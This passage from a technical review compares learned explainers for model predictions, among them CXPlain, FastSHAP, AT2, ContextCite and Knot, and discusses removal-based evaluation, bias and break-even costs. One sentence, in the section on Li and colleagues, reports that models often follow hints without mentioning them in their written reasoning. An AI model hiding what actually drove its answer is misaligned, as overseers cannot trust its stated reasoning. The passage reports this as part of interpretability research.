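where $T$ is the sum of the true removal effects, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s estimate, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the sum of these variances. Features with unusually noisy estimates lose importance to the others. The bias is largest when the total effect is small compared with the noise, as it is for a very confident prediction that no single removal changes much.

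Two other steps in CXPlain add bias before the division. The cross-entropy loss takes the logarithm of the averaged probability, and the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, which makes the loss too high. If one replacement value gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the loss at their mean of 0.6 is 0.51, but drawing only one of them at random gives an average loss of 0.65. Setting negative differences to zero also makes estimates too high on average. An irrelevant feature whose estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1 gets 0.05 on average instead of zero.

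A developer can avoid these biases by training the explainer with the squared error on the raw removal effects, including negative ones, and converting its outputs to shares only afterwards. In the example with A and B, the explainer would learn 0.4 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum gives the correct shares. To avoid the bias from the logarithm, the developer also has to calculate the removal effect from the average loss over the replacement values instead of the loss of the average prediction. This is a slightly different quantity, but even a single random draw of the replacement values gives an unbiased estimate of it.

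### Vision transformers and text classifiers

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), by Covert, Kim and Lee, applies FastSHAP's loss to vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. A vision transformer can ignore a patch in its attention layers, which combine information from different patches, instead of having the patch covered with a grey or black square. The classifier still needs further training with random patches missing to learn to classify incomplete pictures. The explainer starts as a copy of the classifier, with one more attention layer and three ordinary layers that turn the description of each patch into a score for every class. Starting from the classifier's weights makes training faster and more stable because the network already recognises the relevant objects.

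In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), Yang, Yin and colleagues examined how much sampled Shapley values for text depend on chance. With few model evaluations, the highest-ranked words often overlapped little between random seeds, especially in long texts. Stable rankings took thousands of evaluations. Yang and colleagues ran these evaluations once, for a set of training texts, and trained an explainer on the results. It produced accurate estimates up to 60 times faster than the usual methods. *Stochastic Amortization* suggests that targets computed with fewer evaluations would probably have been enough, provided they were unbiased.

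The trained explainer gives the same text the same scores every time, although that doesn't make them right.

### InstaSHAP: additive models

FastSHAP's explainer can use the whole input to score each feature. InstaSHAP, by Enouen and Liu, instead trains an additive model, a sum of functions that each use only one or a few features:

$$F(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

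People can read such a model directly, for instance by plotting each function of one feature as a curve. But many combinations of functions produce the same predictions, because part of $f_{ij}$ can move into $f_i$ without changing the sum. InstaSHAP removes this ambiguity during training by hiding random features and dropping every term that uses a hidden one. The remaining terms have to match the best prediction from the visible features. Each feature's Shapley value is then its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

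$$\phi_i(x) = f_i(x_i) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

One pass through the additive model therefore gives both the prediction and its Shapley values. But restricting each term to a few features limits the interactions the model can represent. If it contains only single-feature terms, a headache gets the same score for every patient who has one, whatever their other symptoms.

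Enouen and Liu also prove that Shapley values can answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models contains interactions. For example, the earlier models "($x_1$ and $x_2$) plus $x_3$" and "($x_1$ or $x_2$) plus $x_3$" have identical Shapley values when all features equal 1, so even a perfect Shapley explainer cannot tell the two models apart using that input alone.

They derive a practical check from their theory. If an additive model trained on the same data cannot match the target model's accuracy, they advise caution with Shapley values. On a task of classifying bird photographs, they report a large gap between the two models' accuracy. Failing the check is a good reason for caution, but passing it is weaker evidence, because another of their theorems shows that correlated features can create interactions in the Shapley calculation even when the model has none.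 In the example of the two thermometers that always agree, the target model uses only the first reading, so an additive model can copy it perfectly. Yet for a patient with a fever, the calculation gives each reading a term of 0.5 and the pair an interaction of −0.5, so the unused thermometer gets a score of 0.25.

### GRAIL: heartbeats and patient data

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions made from time series such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It scores named regions of the heartbeat, such as the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract), because a score for a single moment means little to a cardiologist. It also scores the patient's age and sex on the same scale. In a test with 40 heartbeats, a model that detects thickening of the heart's left chamber relied more on age than on any region of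 the signal in 62.5% of cases.

GRAIL removes a region by generating a plausible replacement for it. It then computes Owen values, which are Shapley values for grouped features that average only over orders in which each group's features stay together. GRAIL took a median of 12.55 seconds per ECG heartbeat, while GRAIL-fast, the learned version, took 0.035 seconds, making it about 360 times faster.

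GRAIL-fast learns from Owen values precomputed for 400 to 1,000 signals. Computing them takes 12.55 seconds per signal, or between 1.4 and 3.5 hours in total. The table shows the average correlation between the ranking of the scores and the ranking of the actual changes in the model's output when GRAIL replaced each region. The last column gives the best result among four existing methods.

| Data | GRAIL | GRAIL-fast | Best existing method |
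|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | 0.872 | 0.556 | −0.114 |
| Artificial signals with patient-style data | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| ECGs from two public databases | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.646 |
| ECGs with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.463 |

The loss from learning was small on the first set of ECGs and large on the artificial signals. The ECGs with age and sex had only 20 test cases, too few to tell whether the gap was due to chance. The comparison with existing methods also favours GRAIL, because the test removes regions the way GRAIL does.

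An earlier version of the explainer used FastSHAP's loss and did much worse on artificial signals, with a correlation of −0.183. Menadjiev and colleagues suspected its simpler removal method, which filled gaps with pieces of other signals. When they trained it with GRAIL's generated replacements, the correlation was −0.195, so the removal method was not the cause. This doesn't show that precomputed targets are better than FastSHAP's loss, because GRAIL-fast also has a different architecture and an additional input. That input is a profile of how blanking out parts of the signal changes the target model's output, so GRAIL-fast has to query the target model for every explanation, unlike FastSHAP and CXPlain.

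### Explainers that select features

Some learned explainers select a few features instead of scoring all of them. L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018), trains two networks together. The selector takes the whole input and picks a fixed number of features, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target model's output from only those features. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published the same year, lets the number of features vary and penalises the selector for each one it picks. Both methods score a selection by how well the predictor performs with it.

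*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), by Jethani, Sudarshan and two colleagues, showed that the two networks can meet this standard with useless explanations, because the choice of features can itself encode the prediction. Suppose a model predicts flu whenever a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. The selector can compute the prediction from the temperature, then select the patient's postcode for flu and shoe size for no flu. The predictor learns that a visible postcode means flu, whatever the postcode is. It reproduces every prediction from one feature, and the explanations never include temperature.

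A less obvious code can leave out only part of the reason. For example, a patient's record might contain test results from two laboratories and a field indicating which laboratory is reliable for that patient. The target model reads the field and uses the corresponding result. A selector can also read the field but select only the reliable result, and the predictor learns to use whichever result it receives. The explanation looks sensible but omits the field that determined which result mattered.

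The remedy in the 2021 paper, REAL-X, first trains the predictor on random selections that don't depend on the input, then freezes it while the selector trains. This prevents the predictor from learning a code. If 30% of patients have flu and postcodes reveal nothing about it, the frozen predictor outputs 0.3 when given only a postcode, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61. Selecting the temperature brings the loss close to zero, so training now favours that selection. In the laboratory example, a positive result alone gives a probability of 0.75 if both laboratories are equally likely to be the reliable one and half of all results are positive. Adding the field that identifies the reliable laboratory makes the answer certain.

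CXPlain, FastSHAP and stochastic amortization do not reward such codes, because no second network learns to interpret the explainer's output. Their training signal comes from removals that do not depend on the explainer's choices. The postcode's removal effect is zero, so giving it a high score raises the explainer's loss. FastSHAP would lose this protection if a developer trained its surrogate on the features that the explainer ranks highest instead of on random subsets.

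A score-predicting explainer can still take a shortcut, such as giving every flu prediction the typical scores for flu. This is an ordinary prediction error, which testers can find by comparing the explainer's scores with directly computed ones. Testing the explanations can also reintroduce codes. If a tester keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new classifier on the resulting images, that classifier may learn to recognise the class from the shape of the visible area. Jethani and colleagues avoided this problem in their image tests of FastSHAP by training the evaluation model on random subsets of pixels.

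## Predicting removal effects in language models

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often using text that a user or search engine supplies with the question, such as a set of news articles. Explaining such a response means finding which parts of that text led the model to write it. Removing parts of the text still works, but a developer has to decide what counts as one feature and how to measure a change in a whole passage. Each removal also takes a lot of computation, because a model with billions of parameters has to process the remaining text again.

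### Choosing the text unit and the output measure

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) divides the supplied text into sources, which can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words, though it mostly uses sentences. As with blocks of pixels, larger sources require fewer removals but locate the evidence less precisely. Single words also have the drawback that the model can often guess a missing one from the rest of its sentence.

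To measure the effect of a removal, ContextCite keeps the original response $R$ and computes how probable it would have been without the source. For supplied text $C$, question $Q$ and response tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the log probability is a sum over tokens:

$$\ln p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

The response already exists, so one pass through the model gives every term. But the sum depends on the length of the response. If a removal lowers the probability of every token from 0.9 to 0.8, the log probability of the response falls by 2.4 for 20 tokens and by 4.7 for 40. The same fall can therefore mean a strong effect on a short answer or a weak one on a long summary.

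A user can also ask about a single statement. ContextCite then measures the probability of that statement given the supplied text and everything the model wrote before it. Those earlier sentences stay in place when a source is removed, which can hide the source's influence. For example, if the model writes that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards and later repeats the figure, it can copy the figure from the first mention, so removing the match report may barely change the probability of the second.

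The alternative is to let the model write a new response after each removal and compare it with the original. This takes more computation, but a paraphrase no longer counts as a change. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) includes a test that compares the meaning of the two responses using BERTScore, an automatic similarity measure. Comparing written responses also works for models that return only text, whereas ContextCite needs token probabilities.

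### ContextCite: a new linear model for each response

ContextCite works much like LIME. In each run it deletes a random selection of sources, each with a 50% chance of being removed. After the runs, it uses LASSO to fit a linear model to the log odds of the original response. LASSO penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero, which suits the task because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs.

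The random selections also change what the scores mean. Let $v_i$ be 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if not, and let $g(v)$ be the log odds of the response. With enough runs and no penalty, the coefficient of source $i$ is

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}\big[g(v) \mid v_i = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(v) \mid v_i = 0\big],$$

which is the Banzhaf value, the average effect of a source over all subsets of the others. Suppose the log odds rise by 4 whenever at least one of two sentences is present. Each gets a coefficient of 2, because it makes a difference only in the half of cases where the other is missing, while single removals would give both zero. The advantage fades as the number of copies grows. If any one of five sentences is enough, each matters only when the other four are missing, so its coefficient is 0.25, and the penalty may reduce it further.

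Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in two ways. First, they remove the highest-scoring sources and measure how much the log probability of the response falls. Second, they remove sources at random many times, add up the scores of the sources that remain each time, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score.

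### AT2: learning which attention heads to use

ContextCite needs a new set of removals for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns from removals once and reuses the result. AT2 uses attention weights, which the target model computes anyway. A transformer language model has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from that token.

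The obvious importance score, the average of these weights over all heads, works well for some models and badly for others. *AttnTrace* (2025) also reports suboptimal results with the average. An example in *RCStat* (2025) suggests why. In one layer of a language model, the best head focused on the tokens containing the correct number and the worst on mostly irrelevant tokens, while the average over heads picked up several unrelated tokens.

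AT2 therefore learns how much to rely on each head:

1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with an input and the target model's response.
2. For each example, hide a random half or so of the input tokens, and repeat this 32 times. An attention mask makes every head ignore the hidden tokens, whereas ContextCite deletes the text.
3. Record the log odds of a sentence from the original response under each removal.
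4. For each head, measure how much attention the sentence's tokens gave to each source when nothing was hidden.
5. Find one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts the recorded log odds as well as possible.

The importance score of source $i$ is then

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its explainer consists of only 1,024 numbers. Suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The averages, 0.4 and 0.3, hardly separate the sentences. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1 and 0.1 for the two heads, the scores are 0.62 and 0.15.

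AT2 predicts the effect of a removal by summing the scores of the remaining sources. Training maximises the correlation between these sums and the recorded log odds within each example. Doubling all the scores leaves the correlation unchanged, so AT2 learns the relative importance of sources but not how far the probability would fall without them. CXPlain's shares have the same limitation.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with ContextCite, which they ran with 32 to 256 removals per response, on four summarisation and question-answering datasets. AT2 did about as well as the versions of ContextCite with many removals, including on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model for which average attention was quite inaccurate. Training on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences. AT2 also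 came close to ContextCite when scoring the intermediate reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B writes out before answering.

| | ContextCite | AT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | none | about 64,000 passes through the target model |
| Each new response | at least 32 passes | less than half the time of one pass |

If ContextCite uses 32 passes per response, AT2 saves computation only after about 2,000 responses. If ContextCite uses 256, AT2 saves computation after about 250. A company that explains every answer its chatbot gives would reach either number quickly, but a researcher studying a few dozen responses would do better with ContextCite. AT2 also requires access to the model's attention weights and separate coefficients for each target model.

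AT2 can fail where attention and influence differ. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, then writes "cat". The model probably attended to evidence for both words, so the evidence for "dog" may get a high score even though the response doesn't mention dogs. They also note that attention weights miss interactions between tokens. Still, AT2's scores were useful on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages hidden among distractors. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by ContextCite's scores from 32 removals.

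### Training a language model to describe the effect in words

An explainer can also be a language model that answers questions about removals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and added a hint that named one of the four options. They recorded the target model's answers with and without the hint. Earlier work had found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

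The explainer receives the question, the hint and a request to say how the target model's answer would change if the hint were removed. If the target model answers B with the hint and C without it, the correct reply is that the output would change to C; if it answers C both times, the correct reply is that the output would remain C. Li and colleagues trained each explainer on 12,642 such questions with the ordinary language-model objective, which raises the probability of the correct reply. The target model stayed fixed, so an explainer for Llama's own answers began as a copy of Llama, and only the copy changed during training.

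They tested each explainer on 1,395 further questions. An exact match requires the explainer to predict both whether the answer changes and what the answer is without the hint. The change score is an F1 score that gives equal weight to the changed and unchanged cases.

| Target model | Explainer | Exact match | Change score | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
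| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |

Llama's score of 63.8% for predicting itself should be compared with Qwen's 56.7% for predicting Llama, not with Llama's 58.1% for predicting Qwen. Llama's advantage is therefore 7.1 percentage points, about four times its standard error. Qwen's advantage in predicting itself is much larger, at 25.3 points. The standard errors are about what sampling 1,395 questions would produce on its own, so they do not appear to include differences between training runs.

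The difference between 83.4% and 63.8% does not show that Qwen has more self-knowledge than Llama, because Li and colleagues gave the two models different hints so that each would have enough changed and unchanged answers. For example, Qwen's hint stated that the answer was B, while Llama's stated that B had been the answer to a previous, unrelated question. The hints changed the answer in 67% of Qwen's test questions and 37% of Llama's.

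Li and colleagues attribute part of the result to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal workings to explain itself. A simpler explanation is that a copy of Llama tends to answer questions as Llama does, including the ones Llama gets wrong, so it can predict the answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. For the Llama target, the self-explainer leads by 7.5 points in predicting the answer without the hint but by only 2.9 in predicting whether the answer changes, which fits this explanation. Giving the Qwen explainer Llama's answers to many ordinary questions would help to separate the two explanations. If the gap then closed, familiarity with Llama's answers would account for it.

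Two other experiments in the paper also point towards similarity between models. In one, explainers predicted what happens when an experimenter overwrites part of Llama's internal state. Llama scored 48.6% when it received the new state as input and 45.2% without it, while Qwen scored 41.7% even with it. In the other, explainers described which inputs activate a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B.

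Training clearly matters, since an untrained Qwen's predictions matched exactly only 8.9% of the time, but the size of the gain is less certain. The untrained model predicted a change for just 8.6% of questions and nearly always gave the right letter when the true answer was unchanged, which implies an exact-match rate of around 20% or more. The 8.9% may therefore be low because the wording was scored more strictly. The training and test questions also share one format, so the scores don't show whether the explainer could predict the effect of removing a paragraph from a report.

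### Knot: predicting the effect of removing several pieces

*Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Knot, which was developed for systems that answer a question from a list of short pieces of knowledge. In the paper's tests, the list had about 11 pieces, including fragments of the supplied text, Wikipedia passages, and subquestions and reasoning steps written by a language model. Some repeated each other and some were irrelevant.

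To create the training data, they removed up to 12 selected subsets of pieces per question and ran the target model again. Each subset's label gives a weight of 0.4 to the loss of correctness and 0.6 to whether the answer changed. Measuring the loss of correctness requires a reference answer, as CXPlain's target does. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with all pieces present, which left about 14,000 labelled removals for training.

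Knot reads the question and the pieces but has no access to the target model's internals. A small frozen language model turns each piece into a list of numbers, and a further network adjusts these in the light of the other pieces. Knot then estimates how strongly piece $i$ covers each of 30 learned factors, as a number $a_{ir}$ between 0 and 1. When a subset $S$ is removed, the coverage of factor $r$ is

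$$v_r(S) = 1 - \prod_{i \in S} (1 - a_{ir}).$$

The predicted effect is a weighted average of the factors, passed through an S-shaped curve. Each piece's score combines this prediction with the output of a second network trained to rank the pieces.

Tong and colleagues chose the formula to avoid counting redundant pieces twice. If two pieces each cover a factor with 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 for removing one and 0.99 for removing both, while a simple sum would give 1.8 for both. But when two pieces can replace one another, as the cough and the fever could, removing one has no effect and removing both can destroy the answer. The formula better describes two pieces that the model needs together, since removing either one causes the damage.

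The S-shaped curve can make up for some of this. If each piece has a coverage of 0.4, the formula gives 0.40 for one piece and 0.64 for both, and a curve with a steepness of 5 turns these into 0.12 and 0.95. But the same curve applies to every question, including those where the pieces are not interchangeable. In the tests, Knot had a lower average error (0.211) than a version that added up separate effects and pairwise interactions (0.244). This supports the formula for the mixture of questions in the data, but establishing that Knot detects interchangeable pieces would take a test on questions known to contain them.

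The table compares Knot with other methods on 500 sampled questions. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effect of removing a subset, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Target-model runs per question | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of removed pieces only | 0 | 0.388 | 0.444 |
| Removing each piece once | 13 | 0.394 | 0.262 |
| Shapley estimates from 16 random orders | 193 | 0.272 | 0.577 |
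| Knot | 0 | 0.206 | 0.715 |

Knot has an advantage here because it trained on this kind of label, while direct removal and Shapley values produce scores for single pieces. The average label ranges from about 0.2 for medical exam questions to 0.7 for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, so an estimator can score fairly well from the type of question alone, without identifying which piece matters. When Tong and colleagues used new removals to test how each method ranked single pieces, Knot's ranking was the best among methods that need no extra model runs.

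They also used the scores to find wrong answers. They removed the two pieces that Knot ranked highest, then kept only those two, and flagged the questions where both changes hurt the answer most. Of the top 10% of questions, 70% had wrong answers, compared with 21% overall. The reported rates for nearly all methods are exact multiples of 10%, which suggests that about ten questions were flagged. Knot's lead over methods at 60% may therefore be a single question. Over the whole ranking, Knot separated right from wrong answers less well than every method except one based on matching words. All the experiments used one target model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

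### Checking the three explainers against real removals

| | AT2 | Li and colleagues | Knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explainer sees | the target's attention weights | the question and hint as text | the question and pieces as text |
| What it outputs | a number for each source | a sentence with the predicted answer | a number for each piece or subset |
| How researchers check it | remove sources and measure the probability of the original response | rerun without the hint and compare the answers | rerun without a subset and compare the answers |

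The explainer's sentence is the easiest to check, because a single run without the hint shows whether it is right. But it covers only the removal in the question, so finding the most important of 98 sentences would take 98 questions. An AT2 score cannot be tested by itself because its scale is arbitrary, so a user has to compare the scores of several sources. Knot predicts a number, but a value of 0.6 could mean either a moderate effect or an uncertain prediction of a large one.

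AT2 computes its scores from traces of the actual run, so the scores can change if an update alters how the target model processes the same text. The other two explainers would give the same output as before. However, AT2's coefficients may no longer suit the updated model's heads, so it isn't necessarily safe to reuse.

None of the three estimates the uncertainty of an individual explanation. Li and colleagues advise validating such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

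### Text that the model already knows

When the target model is a language model, a source may have a low removal effect either because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned the same information during training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page of software documentation that correctly supports the model's answer. If the model already knows the command it describes, removing the page changes little, so the page gets a low score.

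Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other methods by comparing each method's rankings for a base model with its rankings for a copy they had trained further on the relevant knowledge. For LLaMA 3 8B, agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. They regard this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned.

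That standard suits a user who wants to know which passage supports a claim. For a user who wants to know what the model relied on, the score should fall, because the model depends less on the passage. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and their method looks for the causes. Trinh and colleagues did not test AT2, but it learns from the same kind of removal and probably behaves similarly. Tests based on removing text cannot reveal the problem, because removing the passage has as small an effect as the scores indicate.

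Running the model with no supplied text can show whether it needs the sources, since if it still answers correctly, it may not need them. But the result depends on the instructions. When Tong and colleagues ran this check, the model answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly in every dataset, including multiple-choice sets where guessing would do better. They counted refusals as wrong, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge.

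## Comparison with gradient and perturbation methods

Nobody knows the correct importance scores for a large neural network's prediction, so researchers usually compare explanation methods by changing the input according to their scores. In an exclusion (or deletion) test, they remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. In an inclusion (or insertion) test, they keep only those features and measure how much of the prediction remains. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls quickly in an exclusion test and recovers quickly in an inclusion test.

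### CXPlain's own tests

Schwab and Karlen ran exclusion tests on two image classifiers, one separating 8s from 3s in MNIST and the other gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs. On 100 test images per classifier, they masked the top pixels by estimated importance and measured the fall in the log odds. They masked 10% of the pixels in the digits and 30% in the photographs, or about 20 and 59 blocks in maps of 196. LIME and KernelSHAP could query the classifier on 10,000 altered copies of each image. The gradient methods score single pixels, so they summed those scores within each block.

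On the digits, CXPlain with a U-net did about as well as Deep SHAP, the best of the existing methods. On the photographs, it beat LIME, its closest competitor, with a p-value below 0.01. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance among 100 images. The p-value doesn't account for how the order might change with another training run or classifier. The simple gradient and Integrated Gradients did relatively poorly on both sets of images.

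A NeurIPS reviewer of Schwab and Karlen's paper objected that this measure may resemble CXPlain's training target more than the other methods' objectives. When only one block is masked and the prediction is correct, the loss and the log odds rank the blocks identically, so CXPlain trains on the ranking that scores best on the test. But the test masks 20 or 59 blocks together, and a ranking from single removals is certain to be the best only if the blocks' effects are additive. LIME fits its scores to the removal of many blocks at once, so CXPlain's win over LIME was not guaranteed.

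Schwab and Karlen dropped the minus signs from all scores. This may also have helped CXPlain, because LIME and KernelSHAP use negative scores for evidence against a class. If the ranking used these unsigned scores, the test also masked blocks that were evidence against "gorilla". Masking those blocks raises the log odds for "gorilla", which counts against the method. The digit test is also limited, because blacking out pixels can turn an 8 into a 3 but can't add the strokes needed to turn a 3 into an 8.

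Schwab and Karlen also compared the maps by eye. For one photograph, LIME and KernelSHAP gave significant importance to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain gave nearly all the importance to the gorilla. If the classifier used the wall to recognise gorillas, the LIME and KernelSHAP maps are the better explanations, even though a person will prefer CXPlain's.

### FastSHAP's developers test CXPlain

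Jethani and colleagues included CXPlain in the image tests of their own method, FastSHAP. The target models were ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. CXPlain and FastSHAP used the same explainer architecture.

Jethani and colleagues avoided showing the target model images with blank squares by training an evaluation model to reproduce the target model's predictions from random subsets of the pixels. They then removed blocks from 1,000 images, most important first, and recorded how often the evaluation model still chose the target model's original class at each level of removal, from no blocks to all of them. The exclusion score is the average over these levels, so a score of 0.42 means that the evaluation model chose the original class 42% of the time on average. The inclusion score is the same average when they keep the most important blocks instead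 of removing them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 inclusion (higher is better) | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
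| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.01 to 0.02 on either side of each score. On Imagenette, CXPlain ranked in the middle on exclusion, well ahead of Deep SHAP, which it had only matched on the digits. CXPlain had the lowest inclusion score on both datasets, although SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were within the margin of error on Imagenette.

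CXPlain's low inclusion scores may arise because it cannot detect redundant features. If a dog's face and body are each enough for the prediction, CXPlain gives both low importance, although either would do well in an inclusion test. FastSHAP gives both features credit. Jethani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Grad-CAM, which Schwab and Karlen had not tested, beat CXPlain on all four scores. It requires access to a neural network's gradients, so it cannot explain a random forest or a model that can only be queried.

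Neither comparison is independent. In 2019, CXPlain's developers trained CXPlain and wrote their own versions of the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients. In 2021, the developers of FastSHAP, a rival method, trained CXPlain for their comparison, and FastSHAP came first on the exclusion metric.

### How the test changes the ranking

Accuracy and log odds can rank two methods differently. If removing a few blocks lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.99 to 0.55, the log odds fall by 4.4, but the accuracy doesn't change because "dog" is still the most probable class. When Jethani and colleagues repeated their tests with log odds, Grad-CAM moved slightly ahead of FastSHAP on Imagenette exclusion, but CXPlain's position hardly changed. So the choice of measure doesn't explain why CXPlain did better in 2019. Other possible reasons are the removal method, the number of classes, the choice of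 competing methods and the training of the explainer.

KernelSHAP's exclusion score on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.64 to 0.54 when it removed features with a surrogate model instead of zeros, a bigger difference than the one between CXPlain and Grad-CAM. The evaluation model is a kind of surrogate, so the test probably favours explanations that use one.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) shows that the choice of replacement can reverse a ranking even for a linear model. For example, let $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and consider the input $(1, 5)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ should rank first. But adding noise to $x_1$ changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to $x_2$, so under that test $x_1$ should rank first. The paper also proves that for linear models, Integrated Gradients and occlusion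 get the best possible exclusion score when the test sets features to zero, while the simple gradient and SmoothGrad get it when the test adds uniform noise.

Tests of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images showed the same instability in practice. The exclusion ranking changed with the replacement values. The inclusion ranking was more stable, but that is because the inclusion test mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal again. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the score came from images far from the training data.

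None of the replacements Picard and colleagues tested removed information without also producing unfamiliar images. Ideally, most classifiers would give no class a high probability for an image with nothing in it, but for most replacements the classifier confidently predicted some class. They propose generating a replacement image for each classifier that leaves the classifier's second-to-last layer inactive. This is a better compromise by their measures, but results from different classifiers then use different replacements.

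### When training pays off

A learned explainer saves time only after it has explained enough inputs to make up for its training. If training takes $T$ minutes, and one explanation takes $t_{\text{other}}$ minutes with another method and $t_{\text{exp}}$ with the explainer, the break-even number of explanations is

$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{other}} - t_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Jethani and colleagues timed the methods on the same hardware. CXPlain took 538 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 and 93 on Imagenette, then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. The last two columns are based on these times.

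| Other method | Minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 454 | 1,200 images | 85 images |
| Deep SHAP | 5.39 | 101,000 | 15,600 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 561,000 | 92,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 619,000 | 106,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 1.6 million | 358,000 |

The explainer therefore makes up for its training quickly compared with KernelSHAP, but hardly ever compared with Grad-CAM. The break-even points are lower on Imagenette mainly because the explainer trained on 9,469 images instead of 50,000.

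Jethani and colleagues do not state whether the 538 minutes include computing CXPlain's targets. They could, because computing the targets would take about 390 minutes. That estimate is for 197 evaluations of each of 50,000 training images at the explainer's speed of 0.04 minutes per 1,000 images, since the explainer is a slightly shortened copy of the target model's network. If the 538 minutes leave this out, the total is about 930 minutes, and the break-even points rise to roughly 2,100 images for KernelSHAP and 2.7 million for Grad-CAM, which does not change the conclusion.

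In Schwab and Karlen's paper, training the U-net took 8.3 minutes for the digits and 6.2 for the photographs, excluding the time needed to compute the targets. That computation is modest compared with LIME's. Targets for 10,000 training images take 1.97 million evaluations, as many as LIME uses to explain 197 images at 10,000 evaluations each.

Neither paper reports how long direct removal takes, although it produces the scores that CXPlain is trained to estimate. At the speed assumed above, 197 evaluations for each of 1,000 images would take about 8 minutes. CXPlain would then save time only after explaining roughly 70,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 120,000 if the 538 minutes exclude the time spent computing the targets. A developer with fewer images could compute the scores directly, using the model's own predictions as labels, and avoid the explainer's errors.

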